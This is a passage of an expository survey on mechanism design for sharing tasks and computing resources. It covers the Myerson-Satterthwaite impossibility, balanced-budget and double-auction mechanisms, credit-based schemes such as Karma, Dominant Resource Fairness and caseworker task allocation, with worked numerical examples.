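Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no payment rule can avoid this problem in a simple market with one buyer, one seller and one indivisible item. Each party knows only its own value for the item. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere in a known interval, and the intervals overlap. Neither party minds risk. Under these conditions, no mechanism without outside money has all three of these properties:

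- The item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more.
- Honesty is each party's best choice, on average over the other's possible values.
- Neither party expects to lose once it knows its own value.

By the revelation principle, the theorem also covers every form of bargaining between the two.

Suppose an owner's value for a task and a provider's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12. If the provider does the task whenever the value exceeds the cost, the average gain is 2, counting cases with no deal as zero.

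An owner with value v gets her task done with probability v/12. Honesty is best for her only if her expected payoff rises with v at exactly this rate. Otherwise, she would gain by reporting a slightly different value. If an owner with value zero expects to gain nothing, an owner with value v must expect v²/24, which averages 2 over all owners. The same calculation gives the provider an average of 2. Together they must receive an average of 4, but the average gain is only 2, so somebody else has to add the other 2.

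In general, the smallest subsidy is

∫ (1 − F_b(t)) · F_s(t) dt

from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest. F_b(t) and F_s(t) are the probabilities that the buyer's and the seller's values are at most t.

The theorem can fail when costs and values are discrete. Suppose the task costs either 1 or 4 and is worth either 0 or 3, with equal chances. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade without a subsidy. *How Pervasive Is the Myerson-Satterthwaite Impossibility?* used a computer to search for mechanisms in such cases and found that the impossibility often does not apply to realistic sets of values. It seems to return as the number of possible values grows.

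### Payments that flow the wrong way

In the 2011 simulation by Nath and colleagues, the two-stage mechanism sometimes ran a deficit, and sometimes a buyer didn't pay or a seller didn't receive money.

A provider can end up paying even when it does no work. Suppose A is down for maintenance today but will have full capacity tomorrow. B has half its capacity free today, and tomorrow it will have full capacity if it rests today and half if it works. Today's task yields a surplus of only 1, and tomorrow's is an ordinary task. Without A, B should rest today, which gives a welfare of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. With A available tomorrow, B can do today's task. The payment to A today is 1 + 0.9 × 3 − 5.4 = −1.7, so A pays 1.7 while it is idle. It recovers the money tomorrow, when it receives 7 for work that costs it 4. A small provider may still find it hard to accept a charge for a day when it did no work.

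Nath and colleagues conjectured, by analogy with Myerson and Satterthwaite's result, that no mechanism for such markets could combine efficiency, truthfulness and voluntary participation with a balanced budget and payments in the right direction. They didn't prove this, and they left open how large the deficits could become.

### Balancing the budget at the expense of participation

A scheduler without outside money must sacrifice at least one desirable property. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet designed a scheme that is efficient and balances its budget but does not guarantee voluntary participation. Each party's incentive payment is based on the average effect of its report on the others, who fund the payment.

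With values and costs between 0 and 12, the owner pays the provider

3 + (v² − c²) / 24

where v is her reported value and c is the provider's reported cost. She pays this whether or not the provider does the task. If she reports r, she gets the task done with probability r/12 and pays an average of 1 + r²/24. Her expected payoff is vr/12 − r²/24 − 1, which is highest when r = v.

Money moves only between the two parties, so the budget always balances. But an honest owner with value v expects a gain of v²/24 − 1, which is negative if v is below 4.9. A provider with a cost above 7.1 also expects a loss, so such owners and providers would rather stay out.

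Athey and Segal extended this idea to changing states in their balanced team mechanism. In every period, the scheduler forecasts the total value that all parties other than party i will get from then on. It pays party i the amount by which i's new report changes this forecast. The other parties share the cost equally, so the payments add up to zero in every period.

The scheduler measures each change against the forecast from the previous period's reports. This matters because, as Liu explains, parties can use today's reports to manipulate the forecasts on which tomorrow's payments depend. If the others are honest, the changes they cause average zero whatever the previous forecast was, so a party can't expect to reduce what it owes them by distorting that forecast. Honesty is best only on average over the others' current states, which is a weaker guarantee than the dynamic pivot mechanism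 offers.

Participation can become voluntary again if parties stay for a long time and their states keep changing. Suppose the owner and provider above meet in every period, with a new value and a new cost each time, and neither can return after leaving. An owner whose task is worth nothing today expects to lose 1 now but gain an average of 1 in each later period. She will stay if the discount factor is at least one half. If her tasks were always worthless, she would leave at once. Athey and Segal's conditions for voluntary participation similarly rely on patient parties and states that don't stay bad forever.

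### Balanced budgets with interdependent values

The balanced team mechanism assumes private, independent states, so it doesn't cover Liu's settings, where values are interdependent and states are correlated. His original payments create large deficits. In his supplement, he distinguishes three kinds of balance, depending on how much the scheduler can borrow.

The weakest kind of budget balance requires the books to balance only on average over the whole life of the market. Like Sequential-VCG, Liu's solution charges each party a fee that its own report can't affect, so the party still has no reason to lie. Each party pays this fee after the first reports, and the amount depends on the subsidies that the other parties can expect, given those parties' reports. This kind of balance suits a scheduler with access to long-term finance.

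The second kind requires the scheduler to break even on average in every period. Liu achieves this by giving each party an equal share of welfare. In the running example, the owner gains 8 from the task, A loses 3 and B neither gains nor loses, an average gain of 1.67. The owner should therefore pay 6.33, with A receiving 4.67 and B receiving 1.67. Since each party keeps a third of the total welfare, each wants the most efficient assignment.

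If the scheduler could verify every value and cost, it could make these payments straight away. Otherwise it has to base them on the next period's reports, as in Liu's other mechanisms. If the last period is known, the method balances the budget in every other period.

Equal shares also reward parties that contribute nothing. If eight more idle providers joined the example, 11 parties would share the surplus of 5, and the owner would keep only 0.45. She might then prefer to hire A privately.

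The strictest kind of balance requires payments to add up to exactly zero in every period. Liu says achieving this needs further assumptions about how the parties' states are related, and leaves it to future research.

### Returning a surplus

When labs share a server, the scheduler may instead collect money it doesn't need. It can't divide the revenue equally among the labs, because a losing lab would then exaggerate its value to raise the winner's price and its own refund.

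A safe refund depends only on the other labs' reports. Suppose four labs value a server slot at 10, 8, 6 and 2. The first lab wins and pays 8. The scheduler then gives each lab a quarter of the second-highest value among the other three. That value is 6 for the first two labs and 8 for the last two, so the refunds are 1.5, 1.5, 2 and 2. The labs get back 7 of the 8, and none can change its own refund by changing its report. The refunds never exceed the revenue, because removing a lab can't raise the second-highest value. Cavallo's 2008 paper on dynamic mechanisms develops refunds of this kind for labs whose states change.

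### Double auctions that give up some trades

In a double auction, both buyers and sellers submit prices. Myerson and Satterthwaite analyse a simple one that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had studied. The buyer and seller each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. The budget balances, but both sides shade their bids. With values and costs from 0 to 12, there is an equilibrium in which a task owner (the buyer) with value v offers 2v/3 + 1 and a provider (the seller) with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 3. If the task is worth 8 to the owner and costs the provider 6, the owner offers 6.33 and the provider asks for 7, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 2.

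The buyer and seller trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 3. This prevents 44% of worthwhile trades but loses only 16% of the possible gain, because the missed trades are the least valuable. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other mechanism with voluntary participation and no subsidy does better in this example.

A fixed price is simpler. At a price of 6, the parties trade if the value is above 6 and the cost is below 6, and neither has any reason to lie.

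| Rule | Average welfare | Average deficit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 2 | 2 | Someone has to pay the subsidy |
| Balanced payments | 2 | 0 | Some parties expect a loss |
| Midpoint of the two bids | 1.69 | 0 | Both sides shade their bids |
| Fixed price of 6 | 1.5 | 0 | The price rules out many good trades |

With a fixed price, the scheduler can aim for the best result among trades that both sides accept at that price. This works for a single unit, but *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) shows that the impossibility returns when the parties can trade several units or several kinds of goods. A market that sells both processor time and memory could therefore still face it.

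Double auctions lose less when there are many traders. Suppose four owners have one task each, worth 12, 10, 7 and 4, and four equally good providers can do one task each at costs of 2, 3, 6 and 9. The first three pairs should trade, for a total gain of 18. Under VCG, each of the three owners who trade pays 6 and each of their providers receives 7, so the scheduler loses 3 in total.

To avoid the loss, the scheduler can drop the least valuable trade, between the owner at 7 and the provider at 6, and use their reports as prices. The other two owners pay 7 and the other two providers receive 6. Honesty is a dominant strategy, the scheduler keeps 2, and welfare falls from 18 to 17. With k worthwhile trades, this rule loses at most 1/k of the gain.

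Preston McAfee's 1992 version often avoids even this loss. It first tries the midpoint of the first pair that shouldn't trade, here (4 + 9) / 2 = 6.5. Since this lies between 6 and 7, all three worthwhile trades can go ahead at that price. If the midpoint had been outside that range, the scheduler would have dropped the third trade. These auctions assume that a task is worth the same whoever does it, so they don't solve the running example.

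### Credits for unused capacity

Teams in one company or labs at one university often share machines without paying for them. A common rule for dividing the machines is max-min fairness, which makes the smallest allocation as large as possible without giving anyone more than they request. If demands never change, no one can gain by misreporting their demand under this rule, and no capacity that someone could use sits idle.

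In real systems, demand changes over time. Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues (2023), in *Karma*, analysed usage records from Google and Snowflake, a cloud database company, and found that the standard deviation of demand was at least half the average for 40% to 70% of users. Applying max-min fairness separately in each period still uses the machines well, but it does not account for who went without in earlier periods.

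In their example, users A, B and C share six units of memory for five periods. All three have the same average demand, but C needs most of its memory in the last two periods, when everyone is busy. Max-min fairness gives every user two units in each of those periods, so C ends up with half as much as A.

| User | Periods 1–3, either rule | Periods 4–5, max-min | Total, max-min | Periods 4–5, Karma | Total, Karma |
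|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

Karma equalises the totals by keeping a credit account for each user. In this example, each user has a fair share of two units, one of which is guaranteed. The other goes into a pool, and the user receives one credit per period for contributing it. A user who needs less than the guaranteed unit donates what is left and earns a credit if someone borrows it. A user who borrows a unit gives up one credit.

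If the pool doesn't have enough units for everyone, the user with the most credits borrows first. If it has more than enough, the donor with the fewest credits lends first. By the fourth period, C has 11 credits while A has six and B has seven, so C can borrow all three units. After the fifth period, all three users have received eight units and have equal credits.

Vuppalapati and colleagues prove that Karma never leaves a unit idle while someone needs it. Given past allocations, it also makes the smallest total any user has received as large as possible. Users can't gain by exaggerating their demand, because any extra units they get today use up credits and lower their priority later.

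A user can gain by understating its demand, because this saves credits for a busier period. In one example, four users share eight units. A user who needs all eight in the first period asks for none, and gets one more unit over three periods than if it had been honest. With different demands in the later periods, the same lie cuts its total to a third. The gain cannot exceed 50% for a single user with an equal fair share, or 100% for a group that colludes. Gaining this way also requires knowing everyone's future demands.

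The proofs cover only the version with no guaranteed share, and they assume that nobody runs out of credits. Karma therefore starts each user with a very large balance. In tests on production workloads, it used as much of the memory as max-min fairness did. It reduced the differences in performance between users by a factor of up to about 2.4, without changing average performance.

A newcomer starts with the average number of credits, so someone who has borrowed heavily could benefit by leaving and returning under another name. An operator that knows its own teams can prevent this more easily than a public cloud can.

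A bigger limitation for welfare is that Karma treats all units as equally valuable. Sivan and colleagues argue that an organisation's workloads differ in value and that a good mechanism must account for this. Users may also get some benefit from units beyond their stated demand. *Credit Fairness* (2026) cites a proof by Freeman and colleagues that, in this case, a fully efficient rule that works without knowing the future cannot be truthful. Such a rule also cannot guarantee that users do at least as well as they would with their own share.

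### Bidding with credits

Users can show how urgent a job is by bidding credits for it. In *Online Resource Sharing* (2025), each user starts with a budget proportional to her fair share. The highest bidder in each round gets the machine and pays her bid in credits. Credits have no other use, but spending them now leaves fewer to bid in later rounds.

Suppose a lab has a 10% share of a machine for 1,000 rounds and so receives 100 credits. Ideally, it would use the machine in the 100 rounds that matter most to it. If it bids 2 credits in each of those rounds and nothing in the others, it has enough credits to win 50. The other users have 900 credits between them, so they can match a bid of 2 in at most 450 rounds. If the lab's needs are unpredictable, the others can't tell which rounds to block, so they block it in only about 45 of its 100 best rounds.

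The lab can therefore expect about half of its ideal value, even if the others are trying to harm it. *Online Resource Sharing* raises this guarantee to about 59% by having the lab choose its bids at random within a range. The guarantee applies to each user and doesn't require an equilibrium. If bidders do reach an equilibrium, *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (2026) shows that welfare is at least about 78% of the benchmark.

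Guarantees are harder to provide when jobs last several rounds, because a rival can occupy the machine at a low price just before an urgent job arrives. Banerjee, Fikioris and Tardos (2023), in *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources*, set a minimum price for long jobs, so the machine sometimes stands idle because nobody will pay it. They prove that some waste of this kind is unavoidable in any mechanism that gives users a meaningful guarantee.

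Fixed budgets suit a project with an end date. For systems that run indefinitely, researchers have designed closed economies in which credits circulate among the users. These credits are also called karma, although the rules differ from those of the memory system. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) gives the example of two drivers at a junction with nine credits each. The driver in a hurry bids 6 and goes ahead of the other, who bids 2.

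*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) proves that such an economy has a stable equilibrium, but does not explain how users would learn to bid well. *To Spend or to Gain* (2024) studies that question for credit auctions with and without redistribution of the payments. Learning to bid is harder in these auctions than in ordinary ones because a credit is worth only what it will buy later, which depends on how everyone else bids.

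### Sharing several resources at once

When jobs need both processors and memory, Ghodsi and colleagues' Dominant Resource Fairness rule equalises users' shares of their dominant resources. A user's dominant resource is the one they need the largest fraction of.

*Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* (Parkes, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) illustrates the dominant resource fairness rule with nine processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of user 1's tasks needs one processor and 4 GB, and each of user 2's needs three processors and 1 GB. User 1's dominant resource is memory, and user 2's is processors. The rule gives user 1 three tasks and user 2 two tasks, so each gets two-thirds of their dominant resource. This allocation uses all nine processors and leaves 4 GB of memory unused.

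If tasks are divisible and need resources in fixed proportions, the rule has four properties:

- Nobody can get more without someone else getting less.
- Everyone does at least as well as with an equal split of every resource.
- Nobody would prefer another user's allocation.
- Honesty is a dominant strategy, and even a group of users can't gain by lying together.

Total welfare can still be low. Suppose there are four resources and 100 labs. Four labs each need only one resource, each a different one, and the other 96 need all four equally. A lab's value is the fraction of its dominant resource that it can use. The rule gives every lab 1/97, for a total of 1.03. Giving each of the four specialised labs all of the resource it needs would raise the total to 4.

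With m resources, the rule may achieve only about 1/m of the best welfare. Parkes and colleagues prove that the same is true of any rule with even one of the last three properties. In the example, an equal split entitles each of the 96 labs to 1% of every resource, which leaves at most 4% for each specialised lab. No rule that respects this entitlement can achieve welfare above 1.12.

The guarantees also weaken when tasks are indivisible, which is when users can gain from reporting the false task sizes described earlier. Parkes and colleagues prove that no truthful rule can then have both of the first two properties. Their alternative, SequentialMinMax, allocates resources for one task at a time and keeps the largest share that any user holds as small as possible. It has both properties, and no user envies another by more than one task's worth of resources, but users can sometimes gain by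 lying.

### Getting unwanted tasks done

Credits and fair shares work when people want more of a resource. But tasks can be a burden, and an unpaid provider will avoid the hard ones. In *Mechanism Design for Efficient Task Allocation*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) study workers who choose their own tasks and want as little work as possible. If one task takes 1 hour and another takes 10, two workers will both choose the short one, however the planner divides the work among those who choose the same task.

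A subsidy can solve this, and spreading it over more workers can make it smaller. Suppose four workers share a 1-hour task, and nobody chooses another 1-hour task. The first worker to switch would go from 15 minutes of work to 60, so the planner must offer her slightly more than 45 minutes of relief. With two workers on each task, everyone works 30 minutes. Anyone who switched would share a task with two others and work 20 minutes, so slightly more than 10 minutes of relief is enough to keep each worker in place. The total is just over 40 minutes instead of just over 45. The planner must keep the larger offer open to persuade the first worker to move, but doesn't have to provide that much relief once the second has followed.

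A planner without money can threaten to give pointless extra work to anyone who joins an overcrowded task. If the planner sets the right number of places for each task, nobody does the extra work in equilibrium. Gong and colleagues recognise that workers may find this unfair and resent it. In their model, the planner already knows the tasks and the workers' costs, so there are no private states.

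*Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design* (Highsmith, 2026) studies task allocation among workers whose preferences are private. Foster care agencies in the United States often assign each new case to the caseworker who has waited longest. This keeps caseloads equal but ignores that one caseworker may prefer to work with teenagers and another may want cases close to home.

In his alternative, workers report their preferences once. The scheduler gives them budgets of artificial money and finds prices at which their demand for chances of receiving future cases matches the expected supply. It lowers the budgets of workers who would get too many cases and raises those of workers who would get too few. As each case arrives, the scheduler assigns it according to these chances.

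Caseloads are equal on average, but luck makes them uneven in the short run. The median caseworker receives about four cases per quarter, and her expected deviation could be as high as about four. Highsmith proves that no mechanism can be efficient, balanced in the long run and truthful in dominant strategies. As a random market grows, though, the probability that a worker can gain more than any given amount by lying approaches zero. In his simulations, incentives to lie fell quickly as the market grew if the agency balanced the number of cases, but not always if it weighted cases by difficulty.

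Workers may also prefer the cases where they do the least good, perhaps because those take less effort. A scheduler that respects their preferences could then make them happier but worsen the service. Highsmith's test for this uses only past results and a one-question survey. In simulations with about 20 workers, the test correctly predicted whether productivity would rise or fall about 90% of the time.
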